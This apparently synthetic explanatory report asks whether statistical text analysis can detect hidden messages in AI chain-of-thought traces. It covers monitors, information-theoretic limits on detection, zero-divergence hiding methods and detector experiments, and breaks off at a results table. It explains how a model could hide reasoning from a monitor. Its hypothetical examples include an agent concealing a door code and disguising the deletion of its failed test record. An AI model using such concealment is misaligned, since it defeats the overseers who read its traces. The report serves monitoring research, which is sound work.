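# Can statistical text analysis detect hidden content in AI reasoning traces?

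## Reasoning traces, monitors and the ways content can be hidden

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes while it works out an answer or plans an action. Developers, outside evaluators and government institutes read these traces to catch misbehaviour, but a model might put something into the text that these readers fail to see. Methods from two older fields could help. Steganalysis detects hidden messages in text, images and other media. Stylometry measures writing style, mostly to identify authors. Both count features of a text, such as word frequencies or sentence lengths, and compare the counts with those of normal text. Whether this can expose hidden content in a reasoning trace depends partly on statistics and partly on why models write traces at all.

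### Why a model needs its trace

Developers train reasoning models to write a trace before they answer. Schulz (2025) explains in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* that the training reinforces traces that lead to correct or preferred answers, so nobody has to grade the trace itself. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) see this as an opportunity, because an ungraded trace may openly mention an intention that the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

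Korbak and colleagues' main argument concerns the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, which is a fixed stack of layers. To produce one token (a word or a piece of a word), a transformer passes information up through the stack once. A result from an upper layer can reach a lower one only if the model writes it out as a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack when the model produces the next token. The trace therefore serves as working memory. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) gave a small model multiplication problems like 234 × 789. A model that writes down the partial products 163,800, 18,720 and 2,106 can read them back and add them. Without a trace, it has to do all the multiplying and adding within its fixed number of layers.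 Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial steps must pass through the trace at some point.

The steps have to be serial for a model to need to write them down. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, point out that a transformer can compute some running totals in parallel, across all positions of the text, without writing any intermediate values. They contrast this with a shell game in which a ball lies under one of five cups, a list of moves rearranges the cups, and the model has to give the ball's final position. Under a standard conjecture of complexity theory, a transformer of fixed size can track the ball without writing anything down only for a bounded number of moves. On longer sequences, it has to write down the ball's position along the way.

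A trace can also help a model even if the model doesn't use what the words say. Schulz cites an experiment in which models benefited from a run of meaningless filler tokens, because the extra positions gave the network more room for parallel computation. Researchers therefore have to alter a trace's content to show that the model uses it. Skaf and colleagues call a trace load-bearing if the model uses its specific tokens to solve the task. One of their models had learned to track a series of coin flips by writing R for heads and L for tails. When they forced the first entry to be R every time, or L every time, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, which is close to guessing. Forcing only the opening of the entry, without the letter, did not reduce accuracy.

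Current models are quickly becoming less dependent on their traces. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured the hardest mathematics problems that models can solve without writing any working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while the models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that take them about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) connects this ability to the first stage of training, reporting that base models that predict text better also reason better without a trace. The working-memory argument still holds for long enough computations, but models can now do considerably longer ones without a trace.

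### What a monitor does

A monitor is a person or program, usually another language model, that reads a trace to spot misbehaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common for a language model to review an agent's actions, its trace, or both. AI companies, third-party organisations and governments already run such monitors during training, evaluation and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). When a monitor flags a case, the system can block the response, substitute a safer action or send the case for closer review. Traces sometimes contain explicit evidence of misbehaviour, such as the phrases "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", which Korbak and colleagues list. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read traces did better than monitors restricted to actions.

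Schulz builds a safety argument from these pieces. A developer first shows that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without its trace, then that a monitor would catch dangerous reasoning in the trace. The second step fails if the trace can contain dangerous reasoning that the monitor does not detect.

### The prisoners' problem

The standard thought experiment for this situation in research on hidden messages is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons published in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to coordinate an escape. They may exchange messages, but the warden reads every one and passes on only those that he can fully understand and that look innocuous. The sender therefore has to hide what the receiver needs to know in an ordinary-looking message. The warden can stop the plan by noticing that there is a hidden message, even if he can't decode it.

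With a reasoning trace, the monitor takes the warden's place, and the sender and receiver can be the same model, which reads back each sentence as it writes the next. Skaf and colleagues describe this as a model passing information to its "future self". Two prisoners need to agree on a code before they lose contact, or else guess each other's. This is less of a problem for a model that writes and reads with the same network, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) can shape the writing and reading together. The task is harder in another way for a model that uses its trace as working memory, because it has to find each intermediate result, hide it, and read it back before it can find the next one. A prisoner already knows his message when he starts writing.

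### Four kinds of hidden content

*Steganographic messaging* means hiding an already known value inside innocuous text. Suppose an agent holds the door code 427 and writes, in a trace about a business trip: "Trains leave every hour. Book early. The morning train is cheaper on weekdays." The sentences have four, two and seven words. Sentence length is the carrier, the feature that holds the hidden content. This text is a stego text because it looks ordinary but carries a hidden message. Travel notes with nothing hidden in them are a cover text.

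*Encoded reasoning* is reasoning in a form that the monitor cannot read, with no attempt to look innocuous. Suppose a model must track a switch that starts in the off position, and the instructions are flip, keep, flip, flip. The model writes "vek vek dro vek", where "vek" means on and "dro" means off, and it reads each state back to work out the next. The monitor cannot follow the computation, although the text is obviously odd.

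In *steganographic reasoning*, a model carries out a hidden computation step by step inside text that appears to be about something else. For example, it can track the same switch while writing a soup recipe, starting a sentence with a vowel when the switch is on and a consonant when it is off: "Onions go in first. Add a little salt. Simmer for ten minutes. Add the cream last." To write the third sentence, the model has to use the A at the start of the second to determine that the switch was on, apply the instruction to flip it, and find an opening that starts with a consonant and fits the recipe.

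*Reworded reasoning* leaves the meaning in the text but phrases it so that the monitor does not recognise it. For example, an agent about to delete the record of its own failed test might write, "It would be tidier to clear out the older files before the review." An attentive person might well catch this, since nothing is encoded. Skaf and colleagues saw a mild version when a model that lost reward for writing an asterisk in multiplications switched to the word "times". This got past their monitor, which only searched for forbidden strings. They stress that reasoning is obscure only relative to a particular monitor, and that a stronger one may read it easily.

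The literature uses these names inconsistently, sometimes within one author's work. In 2025 Schulz used "encoded reasoning" as an umbrella term for gradual drift away from normal language, steganography, and reasoning in concepts foreign to people. A year later Schulz and colleagues limited it to reasoning that is illegible but not concealed. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) applies the same term to information that an unaware reader will not notice, and shows that the choice of concepts can carry this information, as can the choice of words. Skaf and colleagues call a trace steganographic whenever it is load-bearing and their monitor misses it, even if it looks strange to other readers. Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, objects to this usage because steganography means hiding the fact that anything is hidden. He uses "ciphered reasoning" for roughly what the switch example shows and "dog-whistling"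 for something close to rewording.

The rest of this report uses the four terms only in the narrow senses of the examples. Encoded reasoning is never concealed, steganographic reasoning always involves a computation hidden behind innocent-looking text, and steganographic messaging involves no computation except what is needed to hide the message.

All four differ from a trace that omits or misstates the model's reasons. Suppose a model turns down a loan application because of the applicant's postcode and writes that the income was too low. The text doesn't contain the postcode in any form, so there is nothing to decode. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the text, from coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning that led to the answer. The loan trace is legible but fails on coverage.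 Invented reasons might conceivably go along with some habit of style, but finding that habit would be a kind of lie detection, which is a different problem from finding a hidden message.

Schulz's safety argument can hold despite such omissions. If a dangerous plan needs the trace, a model that omits the plan from its trace can't carry it out. Hidden content is more troubling because the model keeps its working memory but the monitor can no longer read it.

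### How to measure a detector

A detector gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. Schulz and colleagues, for instance, had a language model rate texts for suspiciousness from 1 to 10 and counted anything up to 3 as covert. Two kinds of error are possible at any threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent texts that the detector flags, so 20 alarms on 1,000 clean traces give a rate of 2%. The miss rate is the share of stego texts that it fails to flag, so if 30 out of 100 pass, the rate is 30%. A more sensitive setting lowers the miss rate but raises the false-positive rate.

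AISI used a monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations. Staff revised it several times to reduce false positives, then ran it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. When a detector runs on everything a model writes, false positives are often a tighter constraint than missed cases. With a million clean traces a day, a false positive rate of 2% means 20,000 false alarms a day.

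AUROC measures how well a detector separates stego text from clean text without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random stego text above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two stego texts score 7 and 4, and two clean texts score 5 and 2, the stego text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC covers all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 may still miss most stego texts when its threshold is set for a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

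Many detectors use perplexity as one input. It measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gave the successive tokens probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the perplexity is $(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n}$. Two tokens with probabilities 1/2 and 1/8 give a perplexity of 4, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. "Vek vek dro vek" would score very high because it is surprising text, and even a crude perplexity check should find it. The soup recipe would probably score much like any other soup recipe.

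A monitor that reads for meaning can also do badly on that kind of text. In Karpov's tests, such a monitor caught only about 1% of the texts in which Claude Opus 4.5 had spelled out single digits through the first letters of sentences. A program that counts first letters might do better if the letters differ enough from those in normal writing.

The overseer in this problem has only a trace, without access to the model's internals, a codebook or a second run of the model. The trace comes either from the population of normal traces or from a population of traces with hidden content. KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, describes how different the two populations are. A statistic is any number the overseer can compute from the text, such as average sentence length, perplexity or the output of a trained classifier. The question is whether any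 statistic differs enough between the two populations to tell them apart at acceptable false-positive and miss rates.

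## What a statistical test can catch in principle

KL divergence limits how well any detector can separate stego texts from cover texts, whichever features it measures. Let $P_c$ be the distribution of cover texts and $P_s$ the distribution of stego texts. For a particular text $x$, the ratio $P_c(x)/P_s(x)$ is how many times more often the clean source produces that text than the source with hidden messages does. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over cover texts:

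$$D(P_c\|P_s)=\sum_x P_c(x)\ln\frac{P_c(x)}{P_s(x)}$$

The divergence is in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If a text contains several independent choices, their divergences add, so ten similar choices provide ten times as much evidence as one.

### A limit on every test

The cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed this divergence as a measure of a hiding method's security in 1998, with a fuller version published in 2004. A method is ε-secure if $D(P_c\|P_s)\le\varepsilon$, and perfectly secure if the divergence is zero. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) still uses this measure for messages hidden in language model output.

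Suppose a detector has false-positive rate $a$ and miss rate $b$. Cachin's bound is

$$a\ln\frac{a}{1-b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{b}\le\varepsilon$$

Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, derives this inequality from the theorem that processing data can never increase the divergence between two sources. A detector processes data by turning each text into one of two outputs, "flag" or "clear". It flags and clears cover texts with probabilities $a$ and $1-a$, and stego texts with probabilities $1-b$ and $b$. The left side of the inequality is the KL divergence between these two pairs of probabilities. It can't exceed the divergence between the cover and stego sources, because the detector treats all flagged texts alike, discarding any evidence that distinguished them.

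If ε is zero, the bound implies $a=1-b$, so the detector flags clean texts as often as stego texts and is useless. If the detector never raises a false alarm, the bound becomes $b\ge e^{-\varepsilon}$. At ε = 0.1 nats, such a detector misses at least 90% of stego texts.

### A message hidden in synonyms

Suppose a writer picks "begin" 80% of the time and "start" 20% of the time, independently at each opportunity. To hide a message, the writer turns it into random-looking bits and writes "begin" for 0 and "start" for 1. Each word now appears half of the time, and the divergence per choice is

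$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}\approx 0.193\text{ nats}$$

If the false-alarm and miss rates are both 1%, the left side of Cachin's bound is about 4.50 nats. Dividing this by 0.193 nats per choice gives 23.4, so an overseer needs to observe at least 24 independent choices to achieve those error rates.

A real test needs more than that minimum. The best test here counts how often "start" appears, since the order of the words carries no evidence. With 50 choices, an overseer who flags every text with 17 or more uses of "start" will flag about 1.4% of clean texts and miss about 0.8% of stego texts.

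Suppose an overseer of many traces needs a false-positive rate of 0.1% and accepts a miss rate of 10%. Cachin's bound requires only 12 choices in this case, but the same argument with $P_c$ and $P_s$ swapped requires at least 27.

All these figures hold only if the overseer knows which words to count and how often they normally appear. An overseer who measured sentence length in the same text would find nothing.

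A more careful writer can code the message so that "begin" still appears 80% of the time, with no pattern in the order. The divergence is then zero, whether the text contains 24 choices or 24 million. This reduces the message capacity of each choice only from 1 bit, in the careless 50/50 version, to the entropy of an 80/20 choice, which is $-0.8\log_2 0.8-0.2\log_2 0.2\approx 0.72$ bits.

### Detectors with limited computing power

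Cachin's bound applies even to a detector with unlimited computing power. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), proposed a weaker definition that covers only detectors people could actually run. They describe a game in which a warden receives either stego texts or ordinary texts and has to guess which. The warden's advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

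$$\left|\Pr[\text{warden answers "stego" on stego text}]-\Pr[\text{warden answers "stego" on cover text}]\right|$$

A method is computationally secure if this advantage is negligible for every warden whose running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the secret key. "Negligible" means that the advantage eventually shrinks faster than one over any power of the key length. In the 2009 journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography*, the warden lacks only the key. The warden may know the hiding method and the exact distribution of normal text, and may choose the messages that the writer hides.

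Hopper and colleagues' basic construction uses rejection sampling. The writer and reader share a key and a counter. To hide one bit, the writer draws a possible next passage from the distribution of ordinary text and feeds it, together with the counter, into a keyed function that returns 0 or 1. The writer keeps drawing until the result matches the bit, which takes about two draws, and then sends that passage. The reader applies the same function to each passage to recover the bits.

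If the keyed function were a random coin flip, its result would not depend on what a passage said, and the passages the writer sent would have exactly the same distribution as ordinary passages. The function is instead pseudorandom, meaning that no efficient program can distinguish it from a random one. A warden who could detect the hidden message could therefore break the pseudorandom function. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. If they exist, as cryptographers widely believe, then pseudorandom functions exist too.

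The difference between the two definitions matters when a short key protects a long text. Suppose a 128-bit key drives a million choices. An overseer with unlimited time who knew the message could try every key and see whether one reproduced the text, so the KL divergence is well above zero. No feasible program could try that many keys. A large KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that a practical detector exists, although a small one rules out any good detector.

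The construction also needs text that could plausibly continue in several ways. The 2002 version requires that no continuation of a passage have a probability of one half or more. A step like "12 × 12 = 144" leaves almost no room for hiding anything, because any other continuation would be wrong, while explanations, plans and asides leave much more.

### The square root law

Many hiding methods are imperfect, meaning they slightly disturb the statistics of the text. A writer can limit the disturbance by using only a few of the available choices. *Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011) gives a short derivation of how much such a writer can safely hide as the text gets longer, for independent two-way choices like those in the synonym example.

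Suppose a text has $n$ choices and the writer puts hidden bits into $m$ of them. Normally "begin" has probability $p=0.8$, and in the places with hidden bits it has probability $q=0.5$. If $m$ is a small share of $n$, the total divergence is approximately

$$D\approx\frac{m^2}{n}\cdot\frac{(p-q)^2}{2p(1-p)}\approx 0.28\,\frac{m^2}{n}$$

The first-order effects cancel because "begin" loses exactly the probability that "start" gains, so $D$ depends on the square of the payload. To keep $D$ below a fixed limit, the writer has to keep $m^2/n$ bounded, so the safe payload grows only as the square root of $n$.

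Counting words gives the same result. Each hidden bit lowers the expected number of uses of "begin" by 0.3, while the count naturally varies with a standard deviation of $0.4\sqrt{n}$.

| Choices in the text | Choices with hidden bits | Expected drop in "begin" | Natural variation | Total divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 30 | 40 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 40 | 26 |

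Ten bits are enough to encode any three-digit door code. By Cachin's bound, no test on the 100 choices in the first row can get both its false-positive and false-negative rates below about 32%. A text 100 times longer can hide ten times as much at about the same risk of detection. But if the writer keeps using a tenth of the choices, as in the last row, the drop is more than seven times the natural variation, so a simple count will detect it.

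The last row could also stand for 100 separate traces, each hiding a door code. An overseer who pools the traces can therefore detect a habit that would be invisible in any one of them. If only some of the traces contain a message, however, the pooled count doesn't show which ones. Ker, whose work started with the question of how to test many objects together, still listed good pooling strategies as an open problem in 2010.

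Filler assumes an overseer who knows the distribution of unaltered data completely, but notes that the law applies whenever the overseer can build any detector better than guessing. The writer can hide somewhat more with clever coding, because the choice of which places to alter can carry information. This raises the safe payload to the order of $\sqrt{n}\log n$, but its share of the text still shrinks toward zero as the text gets longer.

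The writer and reader also have to agree on where the hidden bits are. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten places out of 100, so specifying one takes about 44 bits, more than the message contains. Ker reports that a shorter key can work, but that it has to grow at least in proportion to the payload. If it grows more slowly, the overseer can detect payloads that would be safe under the square root law.

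In real text, choices depend on one another. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) proves the law for Markov chains, in which each element depends on the one before, if the writer makes each change independently. Ker conjectured that the law also holds for more complicated sources if dependence fades exponentially with distance. A reasoning trace may refer back to something from many pages earlier, so these proofs may not cover it.

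The experimental evidence comes from images. Filler reports a test of one method for hiding data in JPEG files. Researchers searched for the largest payload that kept a detector's error rate at a fixed level, and found that it grew as the image size to the power of about 0.53, close to the predicted 0.5. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) describes the law as both a set of theorems about models and an empirical observation.

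The law also has known exceptions. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) cautions that the proofs rest on fairly restrictive assumptions, and points to other models in which the safe payload grows in proportion to the length of the text. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) explains one such case, in which the writer keeps improving an estimate of normal text as more of it becomes available. In the synonym example, an estimate from $n$ choices is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The divergence per choice depends on the square of this error, about $1/n$, so the total over $n$ choices stays roughly constant even if the writer hides data in every one.

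This exception matters most for AI models. The square root law assumes a fixed mismatch between $p$ and $q$, but training that penalised a model for detectable traces might keep shrinking the mismatch.

### Hiding with no divergence at all

A writer can preserve the 80/20 split exactly by using range coding, a technique from data compression. The writer treats the message as a number between 0 and 1, say 0.87, and divides the interval in the ratio 80 to 20. Numbers below 0.8 mean "begin" and the rest mean "start", so the first word is "start". The writer then divides the remaining interval, from 0.8 to 1, in the same ratio. The new boundary is 0.96, and 0.87 is below it, so the second word is "begin". The reader narrows the interval in the same way, word by word, until only one possible message is left. If all messages are equally likely, "begin" comes up 80% of the time. Each "begin" reveals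 0.32 bits of the number and each "start" reveals 2.32, for an average of 0.72 bits per word choice.

A language model makes it possible to hide a message in a whole text while still following the model's probabilities, because it gives a probability for every possible next token. Plain range coding divides the possible message values among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities, but Yan and Murawaki found that it still leaves small traces. For example, the 65,536 possible values of a 16-bit message can't be split exactly in the ratio 65 to 35, and the rounding errors grow as the range of remaining values narrows. They fixed this by shifting the message value at each step by a pseudorandom amount that the writer and reader both derive from a shared key. Their method has zero divergence from the model's probabilities at every step and uses nearly 100% of the available entropy. With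 GPT-2, a small model from 2019, it hid up to about 1,555 bits per second.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists iMEC, Discop and SparSamp as other methods that leave the model's distribution unchanged. Two earlier methods, ADG and Meteor, distort it slightly.

These constructions require exact knowledge of the distribution of normal text, which *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, treats as a precondition for perfect security. Filler, Ker and Fridrich considered perfect hiding unlikely ever to work for digital media such as photographs, because neither side knows the true distribution. Simple sources are an exception. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) presents a method for Markov sources that requires knowing only how far back the dependence reaches. If synonym choices are independent,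 for instance, "begin, start" and "start, begin" are equally likely however often each word is used, so a writer can hide a bit in their order without knowing the 80%. In ordinary prose, the dependence has no short, fixed range.

The writer and reader also need a shared key. Without one, an overseer who knew the method could run the decoder and check for a sensible message. *Public-Key Steganography* (von Ahn and Hopper) shows that two parties who have never shared a secret can't hide messages from an overseer with unlimited computing power, although they can still hide them from one with realistic limits on computing power.

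Finally, the writer has to control the sampling. Normally, a random number generator picks the next token according to the model's probabilities. In a zero-divergence method, the hidden message, masked by the key, replaces the random number. Hopper and colleagues' construction also needs a source that can rewind and produce independent draws. They call this source the weakest point of their constructions, since a person probably couldn't write ten independent versions of the next sentence on request.

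### Can a model writing to itself do this?

A model that hides intermediate results in its own trace plausibly knows the distribution it has to match, because it computes its own next-token probabilities at every step and an overseer would expect to see its normal output. But it would have to work out both the normal probabilities and the coded choice in the same pass through its layers, and any error in the 80/20 split would bring back a small divergence. Zero divergence from the model's own distribution is also not enough if that distribution has changed. Yan and Murawaki note that the total distance from the text in the monitored channel can include the distance between that text and the model's ordinary output. If the training that taught a model to hide things also changed its style, that change could reveal the hiding.

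A shared key is easier to arrange in one respect, because the same weights write and read the trace. A code stored in those weights can serve as the key, and an overseer who sees only the text doesn't have it. The code is less secret from the developer, who has both the weights and the text. Together these determine everything the model computes, apart from the random draws, which show up in the text as tokens. Finding a code among billions of weights might still be very hard, so in practice this protection would resemble computational security.

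The model would also have to make its hidden values look random. Range coding preserves the 80/20 split only if all messages are equally likely, and the intermediate results of a real problem are not equally likely. A running total might rise steadily, for example. The model would have to mask each result with something like a pseudorandom function and remove the mask before the next step, without writing anything down. It might learn a cruder mask that evades a particular monitor, but the proofs wouldn't apply to it.

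The biggest obstacle for a model hiding a message is controlling the sampling, because the model only sets the token probabilities and the developer's software picks the tokens. If the model leaves "begin" at 80%, the random draw decides which word appears and the message is lost. To force a particular word, the model has to push that word's probability close to 100%. It could do this for "begin" in 80% of cases and for "start" in the other 20%, and the finished texts would look normal. But a developer who recorded the token probabilities would see near-certainty where a normal model would split the probability between words.

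In other respects the model has an easier job than two separate parties. Yan and colleagues list two practical problems for such methods. The receiver may split the text into different tokens, or may compute slightly different probabilities on other hardware. A model that continues its own trace normally avoids both, because it reads back the same tokens it wrote, on the same system. But it can't code all its results together as one long number, because it has to use each one to work out the next. At 0.72 bits per choice, a three-digit number takes about 14 choices.

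An agent that could run a second language model and control its sampling could meet all the requirements for a text it sends to an accomplice. It couldn't meet them for its own trace as long as the developer's software does the sampling, so a model that hides reasoning in its trace will probably leave some divergence, at least in the token probabilities. Whether an overseer can detect this divergence from the text alone depends on how much the model hides, how much text the overseer can pool, and how precisely the overseer knows what normal text looks like.

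A model's normal text changes as developers keep training it. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) proved in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* that large payloads can fit within the shifts in perplexity and KL divergence that ordinary fine-tuning causes. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that there may be no trustworthy $P_c$ for reasoning traces, because collecting clean traces requires already knowing which ones are clean.

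## Detectors and their measured accuracy

Nobody can write down the exact distribution of clean reasoning traces, so real detectors work from estimates. Some count stylistic features, some use a language model's probabilities, some learn from labelled examples, and some ask a language model how suspicious a text looks.

### Counting features of style

A stylometric detector converts the suspect text and each of a set of reference texts into a list of frequencies. The classic features are function words such as "the", "of" and "but", which appear in texts on any topic. Character n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive characters, capture spelling, punctuation and spacing. With n = 3, "a cat" yields "a c", " ca" and "cat". Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It falls as a text gets longer because common words recur, so a fair comparison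 needs passages of equal length.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) uses a larger set of 67 grammatical and lexical features, which a standard procedure condenses into six dimensions, such as narrative versus non-narrative. It cites classifiers that use stylometric features to tell human from AI writing with 81% to 98% accuracy. Finding a hidden message is a different task, because the clean text and the stego text can come from the same model and share the same stylistic features.

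The literary scholar John Burrows proposed a popular way to turn word counts into one number in 2002. Burrows's Delta measures the distance between a text $T$ and a reference $R$:

$$\Delta(T,R)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{f_i(T)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}-\frac{f_i(R)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right|$$

Here $f_i$ is the frequency of the $i$-th word on a list of common words, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that frequency across the reference collection. If "the" makes up 6.5% of the suspect text and averages 6% across the reference collection, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, it contributes 1 to the sum. In authorship work, the candidate with the smallest distance is the most likely author. An overseer looking for hidden messages would flag traces that are unusually far from a model's clean ones.

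Averaging works well for identifying authors, because an author's habits shift the frequencies of many words a little. It works less well for detecting a message hidden in "begin" and "start", which shifts only two words, but by a lot. With a list of 150 words and the average clean trace as $R$, a clean trace has a Delta of about 0.8, give or take 0.05, if word frequencies vary independently and follow a bell curve. A message that pushes both "begin" and "start" three standard deviations from normal raises Delta by only about 0.03, which is within the natural variation. An overseer would notice the change easily only if they already knew which words to test.

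Style also drifts within texts that have no hidden content. When Milička and colleagues split human-written texts in two, the second parts scored on average 1.5 points lower on the dimension that runs from informational to involved writing. A detector that compares the end of a trace with its beginning could wrongly flag this kind of drift as a hidden message.

### Scores from a language model

The second kind of detector feeds the text to a language model and records the probability the model assigned to each token. Perplexity summarises these probabilities in one number, but it can hide how much they vary. Suppose every token in one short text has probability 1/4, while the tokens in another have probabilities 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8. Both texts have a perplexity of 4, but the variance of the log probabilities is zero in the first and 0.48 in the second. A sender who sometimes has to choose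 an unlikely word to encode a hidden bit may produce this kind of variation.

DetectGPT, a 2023 method for recognising machine-written text, measures probability curvature. It makes $k$ slightly reworded copies of the text, $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_k$, and computes

$$d(x)=\log p(x)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde x_j)$$

Text from a language model tends to sit near a local peak of that model's probability, so almost any rewording makes it less likely and $d$ is large. Human writing usually gives a smaller $d$. Binoculars, from 2024, divides the text's log perplexity under one model by the cross-entropy between that model's predictions and a second model's predictions at the same positions. An odd topic raises both numbers, so the ratio is less likely than perplexity alone to flag a text because of its subject.

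Dimgba and Williams (2026) caution in *STEGOGUARD-LM* that success at telling human from machine text doesn't show that these scores can tell whether an output contains a hidden message when both kinds of output come from the same model.

A detector can do better if it has the prompt and the model that wrote the text. *STEALTH* (2026), a paper that introduces a hiding method and tests detectors against it, describes one test that uses them, the probability integral transform. For each token in the text, the detector lays all candidate tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each as wide as its probability, and picks a random point within the segment of the token that appeared. If the model sampled normally, the points from many tokens are spread evenly along the line. Clusters or gaps mean that something else influenced the choice of tokens. A developer can run this test on its own model's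 traces, but an outside evaluator often can't see the probabilities.

### Classifiers trained on examples

To train a steganalysis classifier, researchers generate clean and stego texts with known labels. A neural network turns the words into vectors, combines them, and outputs a probability that the text hides a message. Training adjusts the network's weights to match its outputs to the labels as closely as possible. The researchers then measure its accuracy on texts it hasn't seen. Unlike stylometry, this method can find telltale features that researchers didn't list in advance.

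Yan and colleagues count 60 such detection methods and 148 hiding methods in their survey. Film reviews, tweets and news articles are the usual test material. Detectors built on BERT, a 2018 language model that reads text without generating it, gradually came to dominate. The five detectors that researchers use most often to evaluate new hiding methods all date from 2019 or 2020. Most of the newer hiding methods can run on any large language model, but the survey lists only five detection methods that can use one. Therefore, when a new hiding method is reported to escape detection, the detectors it escaped are often fairly old.

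### Asking a language model

A language model can also detect hidden content without training on examples of it. Schulz and colleagues showed GPT-5-mini a task and another model's answer, and asked whether any words, numbers or structure in the answer seemed to be there for reasons unrelated to the task. GPT-5-mini wrote a brief explanation, then gave a suspiciousness rating from 1 to 10. They told it to ignore typos, messy reasoning and wrong arithmetic, since these only affect how well the answer does the task.

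This kind of reader can notice a sentence that doesn't belong in a soup recipe, which a word count would miss. It is much worse at noticing small irregularities of form. One scheme in the experiments used a single space for 0 and a double space for 1, and another used plain and bold words. Schulz and colleagues judged all six of their formatting schemes innocuous enough to serve as covers, with a partial exception for one that inserted interjections such as "Hmm." A one-line program that searches for double spaces would find the spacing scheme. Karpov's monitor showed the same weakness when it missed almost all of the digits hidden in first letters.

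In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to recover binary messages from 158 texts, each of which encoded its message in odd and even word lengths. The models were told that there was a message in binary, but the instructions didn't mention word lengths. Gemini-3.5-Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude-Haiku-4.5 one. Gemini-3.5-Flash had written 153 of the texts, so its success may partly come from recognising its own conventions.

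The weaker models improved when they were told how to extract the hidden symbols. On 72 texts with six different patterns, these instructions raised Claude-Haiku-4.5's score from 5 to 57 and GPT-5.4-mini's from 16 to 30. GPT-5.4-mini reconstructed all 72 messages when Tailor and colleagues supplied the correct symbols, so its difficulty was in extracting them from the text. A monitor's task is harder than these models' because it isn't told that there is a message. Giving it the output of simple programs that count letters, spaces and word lengths would probably help.

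### The StegoGuard-LM experiment

Dimgba and Williams tested one detector on the same answers with and without hidden messages. They hid the messages in three ways. Two models with about 7 billion parameters each, from the Qwen and Mistral families, wrote 160 clean answers on ten topics, with a target length of 64 or 256 tokens.

The first hiding method uses token ranks. At each position, the sender lists the model's eight most likely usable tokens and uses a secret key to label them alternately 0 and 1. The sender then picks the most likely token whose label matches the next bit of the message, so every token carries one bit. The second method uses a codebook of synonyms, such as "begin" and "start", and fits only one to four bits into an answer. One answer about debugging software could carry 67 bits in its token ranks but only two in its synonyms. The third method inserts invisible characters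 before the final punctuation mark and serves as an easy control.

Of the 160 answers, 104 could carry a message in all three ways. Together with their clean originals, this gave 416 texts. The detector computed 17 features for each:

- Ten came from two small scoring models. Each model supplied the average log probability, the perplexity, the variance of the log probabilities, the share of unusually improbable tokens, and the variance between sentences.
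- Five measured how much the two scoring models disagreed.
- Two concerned meaning: whether the answer addressed the prompt, and how similar it was to a paraphrase of itself.

Dimgba and Williams combined the features into one score using logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. They trained it on nine topics, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each topic had been the test topic once. They set one threshold to produce about 1% false positives, and a more sensitive one to balance missed messages against false positives. A separate scanner searched for invisible characters.

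| Text | AUROC against clean text | Flagged at the cautious threshold | Flagged at the sensitive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 1 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| Token ranks | 0.986 | 51 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Synonyms | 0.725 | 1 of 104 | 72 of 104 |
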